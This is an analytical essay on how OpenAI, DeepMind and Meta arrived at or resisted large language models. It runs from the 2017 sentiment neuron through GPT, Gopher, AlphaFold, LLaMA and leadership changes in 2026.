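The experiment that pointed towards language was small by comparison. It ran on four GPUs for a month, whereas OpenAI had about 600 GPUs by the following July. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. As it processed the text, the network updated 4,096 numbers, called units, that summarised the text so far.

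The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to judge from those 4,096 numbers whether a sentence was positive or negative. On a standard set of film-review sentences, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, against a previous best of 90.2%. With only 11 labelled examples, it matched an earlier system trained on 6,920.

The researchers noticed that the classifier relied on surprisingly few of the units, and found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. On a second set of film reviews, this "sentiment neuron" alone classified 92.3% correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, the network generated reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and when they fixed it at a negative value, it generated mostly complaints.

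Donnelly and Roegiest (2025), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much a classifier depended on that one unit. Removing it made little difference, and 100 units picked at random could do better than the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment was evidently spread through the network. This undermines the idea that the network stored the concept in one place, but not the finding that mattered to OpenAI, that a network had learned about sentiment just by predicting characters.

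The network had obvious limits. On Yelp's business reviews, the classifier hit what Radford and colleagues called a "capacity ceiling". Using 10,000 times as many labelled examples improved its accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and a simple method based on counting short phrases did slightly better. The network also did badly at judging whether two picture captions had similar meanings, presumably because it had been trained only on product reviews.

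In OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), published alongside the paper, the team said it was "very surprised". The team suspected that the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next, and suggested trying larger models and more varied text. But it was recommending a way to learn useful representations of data, did not suggest that this would lead to AGI, and described the cause of the effect as "more mysterious than clear". Altman was more confident in OpenAI's 2025 anniversary post, where he wrote that the team had seen a language model "undeniably learn semantics rather than just syntax". The discovery did not dominate the leaders' thinking in the weeks that followed. Sutskever's June 2017 update to Musk covered Dota, other games, robotics and self-play, but did not mention the sentiment neuron.

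### From GPT-1 to ChatGPT

Alec Radford, the sentiment paper's lead author, continued the work with GPT-1 in June 2018. The 2017 network had difficulty retaining long passages and handling text unlike its training data. GPT-1 improved on both by using Google's new transformer design and training on about 7,000 books. It had 117 million parameters, fewer than OpenAI Five. GPT-2, released in February 2019, was more than ten times as large as GPT-1 and was trained on some 8 million web pages. It could attempt tasks such as summarising and translating without being trained specifically for them.

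Language was still only one of OpenAI's priorities. In a December 2018 email to Musk, Altman wrote about a final Dota tournament, then robot hands, and then "fast progress on language", which he hoped would lead to generated short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the next year. The next part of the email is blacked out, so he may have written more about language. Karen Hao, who visited OpenAI for MIT Technology Review, reported in February 2020 that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, described its projects as a portfolio of bets. The language team was betting that a system could learn a great deal about the world from text, while the robotics team was betting that intelligence needs a body. Amodei told her that some people at OpenAI had been sceptical of relying on language alone.

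GPT-3, released a few months later, was OpenAI's first major commitment to language. It kept GPT-2's basic design but had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI's experiments had suggested that prediction error would keep falling predictably as models grew. Microsoft provided the large computing cluster needed to train GPT-3.

OpenAI could use that cluster because of decisions it had made partly for its work on games. In a later account of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI wrote that it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. It had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. This is a defendant's recollection, but messages from the time support its outline. In July 2017 Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed.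 By March 2018 Altman was considering capping investors' returns at 50 times their stake. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019, and that July Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider.

OpenAI therefore created the for-profit company out of a belief in scale more than in language. Fear of falling behind Google also gave it a reason to raise billions, whatever it believed about the route to AGI. Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant next to Google and DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources.

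OpenAI's robot hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube in 2019, but in 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the work, said that OpenAI had disbanded the robotics team for lack of data. The Dota developers had raised the same problem in 2019, when they warned that learning from so much experience could be impractical outside a game or simulation. Language models could learn from the enormous amount of text that people had already written.

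Some of the people who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 left to pursue the same approach at a new company. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. He has said that the group believed language models would keep improving with more computing power, but that making them safe would take work beyond scaling. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to pursue this approach, though they remained committed to it. Anthropic's model, Claude, became one of the main competitors to OpenAI's models.

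OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without expecting much of it. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training around August and that he was confident it would change the world. ChatGPT used the older GPT-3.5. Staff could see only its flaws, and OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test it. The company planned to use the release to try out its infrastructure before GPT-4 arrived. If Brockman's memory is right, OpenAI had committed to language models well before it knew how popular a chatbot would be.

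OpenAI also used its earlier research on reinforcement learning to build ChatGPT. One of the three results from 2017 that Altman calls foundational was a method of training a system on people's preferences between two behaviours. OpenAI used a later version of this method to make GPT-3.5 better at conversation, training it with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. Reinforcement learning became even more important in o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024.

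### Closing Sora

In 2026 OpenAI gave up another route, its video generator Sora. Sora could produce realistic clips from a written description, and some researchers saw such systems as a step towards world models. Bill Peebles of the Sora team explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that most language models generate one token at a time, while Sora used diffusion. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a complete clip.

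OpenAI shut down both the app and the model. Brockman told the journalist Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the Sora models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, and that OpenAI lacked the computing power to pursue both. He considered the debate over how far text models could go settled, saying "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI kept its image generator, which was also popular, because it was built on the GPT design. OpenAI continued research on Sora's technology for robotics, on a smaller scale according to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*.

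Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models. "Absolutely, yes," Brockman replied, adding that "you have to make a bet". He was more certain of reaching AGI than the evidence allows, since a system can improve for years and still fall short of it. But his answer shows that he saw the closure as a choice between technical routes, with possible drawbacks.

Closing Sora was also a commercial choice. Brockman said that OpenAI's two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems, and that it didn't have enough computing power even for those. He told Stratechery that Sora belonged to the entertainment side of the consumer business, which OpenAI could no longer put first. OpenAI might have closed an expensive video app for these reasons even if its executives had no opinion about the route to AGI.

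A few months later OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer and a leader of Google's Gemini models. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) reported the move in June, and the publication Transformer wrote that his job was to study new architectures. The hire looks like a hedge against the transformer reaching its limits. It is a weaker hedge against the failure of language models in general, because a network with a different design could still learn mainly by predicting text. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a future system is "a transformer or something else" is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt to what people need.

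### Did OpenAI find its bet or start with it?

The documents from 2016 describe robots, games and language agents, and a chief scientist who thought the crucial ideas were missing. They fit Altman's recollection that it was "difficult to figure out what specifically to work on" much better than they fit Brockman's. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI started by asking "what is the path to AGI that we believe in?" and then focused hard on it. The evidence from the time suggests that OpenAI came across language models while trying many things, and that its leaders did not put them at the centre of their plans until at least 2019.

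OpenAI's belief in scale more likely shaped the lab. Sutskever and Brockman had put it in writing by the summer of 2017, before OpenAI created its for-profit company, signed the Microsoft deal or trained any of the GPT models. OpenAI could also have taken other routes, since its staff had built a champion Dota program and a dexterous robot hand. It had not clearly given those up for language until about 2019. After that, it ended the robotics team and put far more computing power into GPT-3 than into any earlier language model.

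Trying many things doesn't explain why OpenAI, rather than another lab, built GPT-3. Google had invented the transformer, and in July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain alone had about 100,000 GPUs, more than 150 times as many as OpenAI. Google trained language models too, but OpenAI was the first to make one as large as GPT-3. Its leaders had already learned from Dota to expect that a method which worked a little would work much better at a larger scale. By 2020 OpenAI also had an investor and needed something to sell, and a model that could write was a more promising product than one that could play Dota. But its leaders had already expressed their belief in scale in emails in 2017, before there was any such product.

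## DeepMind: agents, games and neuroscience

DeepMind's founders, unlike OpenAI's, had a route to AGI in mind from the start. By 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had worked on video games, the brain and the theory of learning machines. In their business plan, they dismissed the idea that language was the key to intelligence.

### Where the conviction came from

As a teenager, Hassabis worked at a game studio, programming the behaviour of computer-controlled characters. He later founded his own studio, Elixir, and recruited his classmate David Silver. Millicosm's *Book Review* (2026), a blogger's response to Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, describes their plan for a political simulation with hundreds of characters, each with their own personality. The computers of the time couldn't run it, and after years of delay the studio released a reduced version that disappointed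 players. Hassabis came away convinced that hand-written rules would not lead to powerful AI. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience, studying the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to remember events and imagine new ones.

Legg came from theory. He took his doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, a specialist in mathematical models of superintelligent machines, and proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence in his thesis, according to a profile in StratML, a collection of organisations' strategic plans. The definition scores an agent by the reward it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate:

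score = Σ 2⁻ᴷ V, summed over all environments

V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one with a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. But the formula shows that, before DeepMind existed, Legg understood intelligence as success at earning reward in many different environments.

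Silver was burnt out when he left Elixir. He went to the University of Alberta, where Richard Sutton helped supervise his doctorate on reinforcement learning in the game of Go, and later joined DeepMind.

Hassabis and Legg met at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*. Its director, Peter Dayan, had helped connect reinforcement learning with the brain. Some brain cells release more dopamine when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. In 1997 Dayan and two colleagues argued that this pattern matches the error signal in a learning algorithm that Sutton had developed. Researchers at Gatsby could therefore see studying the brain and building agents that learn from reward as parts of the same project.

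Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk Hassabis gave near San Francisco in August 2010 on approaches to building AGI, in which he stalled nervously before saying the term. Three months later, Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

### What DeepMind took from the brain

Hassabis continued to argue for neuroscience after DeepMind became famous. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) complained in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that AI and neuroscience researchers were talking to each other less, and argued that AI would benefit from a better understanding of biological brains. In *AI and Neuroscience*, a summary for DeepMind's website, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) called ideas from neuroscience an "often overlooked" reason for recent progress, alongside new statistical methods and faster computers.

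Experience replay is the standard example of the link between DeepMind's agents and neuroscience. At each step of play, DeepMind's Atari program, DQN, recorded the screen, its action, the reward and the next screen. It then trained on random samples of these records instead of only on its latest moves. Successive screens in a game are nearly identical, so a program that learned only from the latest ones would keep adjusting to the current stretch of play and lose what it had learned earlier. Replay also let DQN learn from the same experience many times. R&D World connects the technique to a 1995 theory of memory, in which the hippocampus stores events quickly and the rest of the brain learns from them slowly. In the same article, Hassabis said an extended version of this theory could help guide the search for AGI.

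Neuroscience contributed less to experience replay than this suggests. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin used the technique in reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before the best-known report that the hippocampus of a sleeping rat repeats patterns of activity from the day. DeepMind (2019) itself described the two lines of research as "parallel tracks". The resemblance probably gave DeepMind more confidence in an existing technique. Computer scientists improved replay by choosing the most salient memories first, and neuroscientists later borrowed a version of this method to explain recordings from brains.

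Elastic weight consolidation, a DeepMind method from 2017, draws more on neuroscience. A network that learns a second task tends to overwrite what it learned for the first. Brains seem to prevent this partly by making important connections harder to change. DeepMind's researchers estimated how much each parameter mattered to the old task and penalised changes to the important ones. This let a single network learn several Atari games in turn. The transformer, which Google Brain published in the summer of 2017, came out of work on machine translation and drew little on neuroscience, but it has influenced AI far more than either of these methods.

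### Why games and not text

DeepMind's founding business plan listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses", as quoted in an excerpt from Mallaby's book in UX Magazine. The plan is stronger evidence of what the founders believed than a later interview would be, although Mallaby shortened the passage and chose it after ChatGPT had made it interesting.

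Hassabis told Mallaby that he used to ask himself how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought the person would know a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash, and could hardly imagine what it feels like to lift one. AI systems of the 1990s had the same problem. A database might record that a dog has legs, but nothing in it connected the word "legs" to the legs in a photograph. Hassabis concluded that a machine must act in the world to understand it, either through a robot's body or in a simulation.

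Games were a cheap and fast way to do this, because a simulated agent can't break anything expensive and can fail thousands of times overnight. DeepMind began with games from the 1970s and 1980s and trained the same program design on 49 of them. This came close to the spirit of Legg's definition, since a program that did well at only one game would have scored badly overall. DeepMind then moved on to Go, and later to more complicated video games such as Quake III and StarCraft II.

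DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 partly because even simulated experience takes a lot of computing power. A review of Mallaby's history, posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg seemed not to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

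### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, DeepMind's greatest scientific success, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make up its chain. It used neither games nor trial and error, and it could not learn by self-play as AlphaGo had, because predicting a protein's shape involves no opponent and no quick test can show whether a prediction is right.

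AlphaFold learned from existing data instead. Laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 protein structures through slow and expensive experiments. Sequences are much cheaper to read, and databases held billions of them. As Millicosm explains, DeepMind looked for clues to a protein's shape in the sequences of its evolutionary relatives. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, then when one mutates, the other often does too, even if they are far apart in the chain, so pairs that change together are likely to be neighbours.

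In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 processed these comparisons with a network related to the transformer. It was trained partly to fill in amino acids that the developers had hidden, which is close to what a language model does with words. Its method had more in common with GPT-3 than with AlphaGo. DeepMind later released more than 200 million predicted structures, covering nearly all known proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the work, and The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, calls it Hassabis's proudest moment.

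AlphaFold shows that DeepMind would drop trial and error when another method suited a problem better. Protein folding does resemble Go in having a clear measure of success. A Go program wins or loses, and researchers can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured in a laboratory.

### Gopher and Sparrow

DeepMind also built a large language model sooner than most people outside the company knew. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) records that DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, on 4,096 of Google's own AI chips. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Training it took about 6.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, more than nine times as many as training OpenAI Five.

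DeepMind announced Gopher on 8 December 2021, about a year after training finished, and kept the model for its own researchers. One intended use was to study "how strong language models can contribute to AGI", so by then DeepMind took the possibility seriously. Its researchers cited earlier work by Legg and Hutter on the link between intelligence and compression. That work was relevant because predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task, so Legg's theory had always been compatible with learning from text.

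The paper has 80 authors, and Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then a senior researcher, appear among its advisers. DeepMind evidently put real effort into Gopher, but it did not reorganise around language. The announcement, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), presented such models as "part of a broader portfolio of AI research".

Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where they could be compared, with the largest gains in areas such as reading comprehension and fact-checking. Greater size helped much less with mathematics and logic, which gave sceptics some encouragement. Rae and colleagues suggested that this might be an inherent limit of learning to predict text, but added that new reasoning abilities might still appear in larger models.

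DeepMind also had a chatbot before ChatGPT. In 2021 its researchers found that their language model Gopher could hold a surprisingly coherent conversation if they gave it suitable instructions, but it also confidently stated falsehoods. In September 2022 they published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up evidence through Google. They had trained it with reinforcement learning from people's judgements. When testers tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules, they succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the Sparrow paper.

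### The merger and Gemini

Google saw ChatGPT as a threat to its search business and declared a "code red". According to The Spectator, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanded that DeepMind switch to building its own large language model. DeepMind merged with Google Brain in April 2023, with Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the merger would speed up progress and help them build more capable systems more safely. About five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn", according to the LessWrong reviewer.

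Google DeepMind's main product was Gemini, a family of language models that also handle images and sound. After years of seeking more independence from Google, DeepMind was now responsible for one of Google's most important products. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would lead a new scientific board to oversee the lab's research.

Gemini took more than two years to overtake its rivals. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025, and that OpenAI then declared its own code red.

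### What Hassabis says he got wrong

In interviews over the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby that he had made two mistakes about language. He had thought that text was too poorly grounded to teach a machine about the world, and that human life was too varied for any amount of text to capture.

On grounding, he now thinks language conveys more about the world than he had assumed. He attributes this to the people companies hire to test language models and give feedback. These people have handled glasses and seen dogs, so the models learn from them how words relate to things.

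This can only be part of the explanation, because language models knew a good deal about the physical world before anyone gave them such feedback. Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on PIQA, which asks which of two methods would work for an everyday physical task. Gopher had learned only to predict text, yet it scored 81.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. That text, like the feedback, came from people who have experienced the world, so it could have supplied most of the grounding. PIQA doesn't test whether a model can judge the weight of a glass or pick one up, which was the harder part of Hassabis's original objection.

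His second mistake was to overestimate how much information was needed. He told Mallaby that five or ten years earlier he might have guessed that describing the range of possible human behaviour would take 10⁵⁰ bits. The internet contains roughly 14 trillion words, or about 10¹³, and a model trained on them seems to cover most of that range. Converting words to bits would barely narrow the gap between the two figures. He said he would have expected the result of training on so little text to be "pathetic".

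Hassabis infers how varied human life is from how well language models perform. But people test these models mostly with text tasks, which hardly measure skills that people rarely write down, such as balancing on a bicycle. The success of language models shows that 10¹³ words are enough for a great deal of useful behaviour, but it doesn't show that those words cover nearly everything people do.

Neither admission means accepting that text is enough for AGI. DeepMind has kept working on simulated worlds, including with Genie, a system that generates environments an agent can explore.

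### The 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and was responsible for Gemini, the lab's frontier research and the Gemini app. Nobody replaced Hassabis as chief executive. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, left the same day to found a company with three colleagues.

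Pichai explained the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which he wrote with Hassabis. He said that the company had to speed up its work at the frontier, and that Hassabis could now give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He also planned to do more at Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-discovery company he still led. In a public post quoted in AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), he listed scientific breakthroughs among his aims.

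The handover had begun much earlier. In June 2025, Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* reported that Kavukcuoglu had become Google's chief AI architect, a new post that also reported directly to Pichai. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026), two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that he had not been forced out and that he found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. Kavukcuoglu was part of DeepMind's tradition. He had studied under LeCun, started DeepMind's deep learning team and worked on DQN.

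Google was under pressure at the time. It had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but still hadn't. Albergotti estimated that its models were about six months behind the best at writing code. Jumper had left for Anthropic, and Shazeer for OpenAI. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google did not connect the change of leadership with the delays.

Some critics thought DeepMind's research was too broad. Millicosm argued that other labs had concentrated on language models while Hassabis pursued weather prediction, automated theorem-proving and new ways of generating video and text. It said these bets had not succeeded. Dan Shipper, who runs a company that sells AI subscriptions, told his followers that Google needed to catch up on coding. Axios quoted his view that Hassabis considered work such as world models more important to his long-term goal, even if it mattered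 less to competition now.

Three DeepMind engineers gave Nolan a different explanation, blaming the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One said that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. By this account, Google had focused on language models but chosen the wrong use for them. A spokesperson acknowledged that Google needed to improve at coding and at tasks that models carry out on their own.

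The engineers were anonymous and some were clearly unhappy, but they were closer to the decisions than the outside critics. The critics don't say how much computing power or how many staff the other projects took from Gemini. Millicosm concedes that Google DeepMind was several times larger than Anthropic and asks why it couldn't pursue both Gemini and the other projects. The blogger eventually answers that Hassabis never persuaded his staff that AGI was near, and didn't act as though he believed it himself, or he would have invested more in coding assistants than in quantum chemistry. Google has since released Gemini 4, which was among the strongest public models by December 2026, so whatever caused the delays did not stop Google from competing with the other leading developers.

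### Conviction, culture or caution?

If a conviction shaped a lab, the belief should be on record before the decision. DeepMind easily passes this first check, because Legg's thesis and the business plan both came before the Atari programs.

DeepMind's founders gave up little by starting with games in 2010, because no language model could then write a coherent page. Language models were a more realistic option by 2018, when DeepMind had access to Google's chips and Google Brain had published the transformer. About six months after OpenAI described GPT-3, DeepMind had trained a larger model, which suggests that it could have done so earlier if its leaders had wanted to.

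By waiting, DeepMind gave up the chance to be first. But it never relied entirely on trial-and-error learning, since it was also funding AlphaFold and, by 2020, Gopher. Its research was more varied than its reputation suggests, and its conviction about trial-and-error learning shows mainly in its work before 2020.

The lab's culture may explain as much of the delay as its theory of intelligence does. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a blog post by a former employee, points out that GPT-3 didn't solve anything the way a program can solve Go or protein folding. Nobody knew in advance how good it had to be to count as a success. The former employee thinks a lab that measured itself by papers in top journals was unlikely to spend heavily on such a project. This would also explain why DeepMind built AlphaFold, which a belief in trial and error does not. In a passage that the LessWrong reviewer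 quotes, Mallaby adds that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer concludes that DeepMind underestimated the value of scale in about 2019. DeepMind already employed Sutton, who published *The Bitter Lesson* that year.

The main rival explanation is Google's caution about products, which accounts for a different part of the delay. A company worried about its reputation or its search business might refuse to release a chatbot that invents facts, but it could still train one in private, as DeepMind did with Gopher and Sparrow. Caution is therefore a good explanation for why the public saw ChatGPT first, but a poor one for why OpenAI trained GPT-3 first. DeepMind's researchers also promised to remain "cautious and thoughtful" when they announced Gopher, and other AI companies were slow to release their models at the time.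 ChatGPT's popularity then put companies that held back at a commercial disadvantage.

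## Meta: a chief scientist against language models

Yann LeCun had less power at Meta than Hassabis had at DeepMind or Brockman and Sutskever had at OpenAI. He never ran Meta's AI products, and he ran its research lab, FAIR, for only the lab's first four or five years. After that, he advised on scientific goals while other people controlled staff and budgets, and Mark Zuckerberg could overrule all of them.

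### What LeCun controlled

Zuckerberg approached LeCun in 2013 with what Quartz called "a blank check" to build the world's best AI research lab. As director of FAIR, LeCun reported to the chief technology officer, as did a separate group, Applied Machine Learning, which put AI into the News Feed and other products. By January 2018 FAIR had about 100 staff in six locations, some of whom worked on language. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* reports that LeCun had called the lab's work on understanding dialogue its biggest project. Facebook wanted that work for M, a text-based assistant that relied on human workers behind the scenes. M reached only a small group of users in California, and Facebook closed it in January 2018.

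In the same month, Facebook hired Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, to oversee both groups. LeCun became chief AI scientist and reported to Pesenti. He kept control of FAIR's research direction but gave up its daily operations, and told Quartz he was "quite happy" to hand over the management of more than a hundred researchers. Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, said in City AM's *Facebook hires Jerome Pesenti, an expert from UK startup BenevolentAI* that LeCun could now "fully focus on the research agenda". In a January 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, LeCun said that he had more or less hated being a director. The change came five months before OpenAI released GPT-1, so his doubts about language models can't have caused it.

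Setting a research direction gives a person only limited power in a lab whose scientists expect to choose their own projects. LeCun also did not control the budget, and by the end he could not protect even work close to his own. When Meta closed FAIR's robotics group, he told MIT Technology Review that it was a strategic mistake, but added that he was not the lab's director.

### From the cake to the dead end

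In a talk at a machine learning conference in December 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, which he later renamed self-supervised learning, was the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He based the proportions on how much information each kind of feedback contains. A reward gives a machine a few bits once in a while, and a label gives it 10 to 10,000 bits per example. Predicting the missing part of a video gives it millions, so a machine with a lot to learn must learn most of it by prediction.

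LeCun's comparison of reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake was unfashionable, because DeepMind's AlphaGo had made the method famous that March by beating one of the world's best Go players. But six years later, OpenAI built ChatGPT roughly as the cake analogy described. The company trained a model to predict text, then showed it examples of good answers, then applied a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning. LeCun differed from OpenAI in expecting machines to learn about the world mostly from video.

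LeCun's 2022 position paper came two years after GPT-3 and five months before ChatGPT, so his doubts about language models predated ChatGPT's success, though he put them more bluntly afterward. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that a large language model was an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. By April 2024 he was calling such models "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end", as quoted in Gizmodo's *‘Imagine a Cube Floating in the Air’*. FAIR released LLaMA three weeks after the first remark, and Meta released Llama 3 in the same month as the second.

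In March 2024, LeCun named four abilities that language models either lacked or had only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The following year he was advising researchers not to work on language models at all, as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* recorded.

LeCun told MIT Technology Review that language models were extremely useful for writing, research and programming, and might coordinate the other parts of a larger system. The AI critic Gary Marcus has accused him of defending language models "belligerently" and then changing sides, according to Gizmodo. LeCun's tone did change, but it is consistent to believe that language models are good tools and that larger ones will not lead to human-level intelligence.

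### OPT, Galactica and LLaMA

FAIR had strong language researchers before GPT-3. In 2019 some of them worked with the University of Washington to retrain BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, for longer and on ten times as much text. Their version, RoBERTa, matched or beat every model published since BERT. This gave FAIR its own evidence, a year before GPT-3, that more training on more data could improve a model as much as a new design.

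Even so, Meta took almost two years to match the size of GPT-3, which DeepMind had passed in about six months with Gopher. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT, which had the same 175 billion parameters as GPT-3, and let researchers request a copy. The team trained it on 992 GPUs and published a log of the work. Hardware failures forced at least 35 restarts in about two months. OPT was useful to scientists who couldn't inspect OpenAI's model, but it did not move Meta ahead.

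Meta released Galactica on 15 November 2022. It had trained the 120-billion-parameter model on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. The model scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49% for GPT-3. Meta put a demonstration online and suggested that people use it to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to produce confident nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Scientists objected that fake papers in a convincing academic style could do harm, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

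LeCun had promoted Galactica as an aid to writing papers. When it went offline, he complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". Within two weeks OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and warned users about its mistakes, whereas Meta had presented Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge. LeCun defended Galactica even though its withdrawal gave him a good opportunity to argue that Meta should stay out of language models.

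Meta's first clear success with language models was LLaMA, released in February 2023 in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. FAIR's researchers made the models smaller than OPT but trained them on far more text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of its size. According to Sifted, much of the work took place in a Paris lab that LeCun had pushed Meta to open in 2015. His push for the lab may have been his most concrete contribution. *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, French Tech Journal's summary of a May 2026 interview, says that he had "zero technical influence on Llama".

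The teams behind OPT and LLaMA competed for computing power. Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* describes a rift between researchers in the United States and Paris, and departures on both sides. Meta eventually scrapped OPT and moved members of both teams to Llama 2.

*The Wall Street Journal* interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees in 2023 about why Meta had no leading product of this kind. *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, a summary of its report, lists staff turnover, misaligned priorities, too little processing power and caution after earlier controversies. It also says language researchers struggled to get computing power and engineering help because of LeCun. Six of LLaMA's 14 authors and eight of OPT's 19 had left or were about to.

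### The product group

In February 2023 Zuckerberg created a separate group to build generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products* reports that top executives oversaw the group and wanted its models in all of Meta's products. FAIR had built the first LLaMA, but the product group built Llama 2 and every later Llama model, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. LeCun's doubts could hardly deprive Llama of staff or computing power once its developers no longer worked in his lab.

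LeCun did influence how Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, an account of a talk he gave in 2026, he recalled weekly debates among Meta's leaders about whether to let other companies download the model and build on it. He said that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer by then, argued strongly for doing so, and that Zuckerberg finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." LeCun may be overstating his part, but his account fits his long record of arguing for open research. It also suggests that he influenced Zuckerberg more on openness than on what Meta should build.

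Meta then spent heavily on language models. The largest version of Llama 3, from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, over ten times as much text as it used for the first LLaMA, with up to 16,000 of the most powerful GPUs available. The Pragmatic Engineer considers Llama 3 Meta's most competitive language model. In January 2024, Zuckerberg had combined FAIR and the product group in one organisation to speed up work on AI assistants, Fortune (2024) reported. LeCun kept his title and went on criticising language models in public.

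### The Llama 4 scores

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a failure for Meta, and the company's published scores made the failure worse. Meta advertised that one of the models, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare two unnamed models' answers and vote for the better one. In the fine print, Meta said that it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that anyone could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Users also found that Llama 4 performed worse than Meta's figures suggested.

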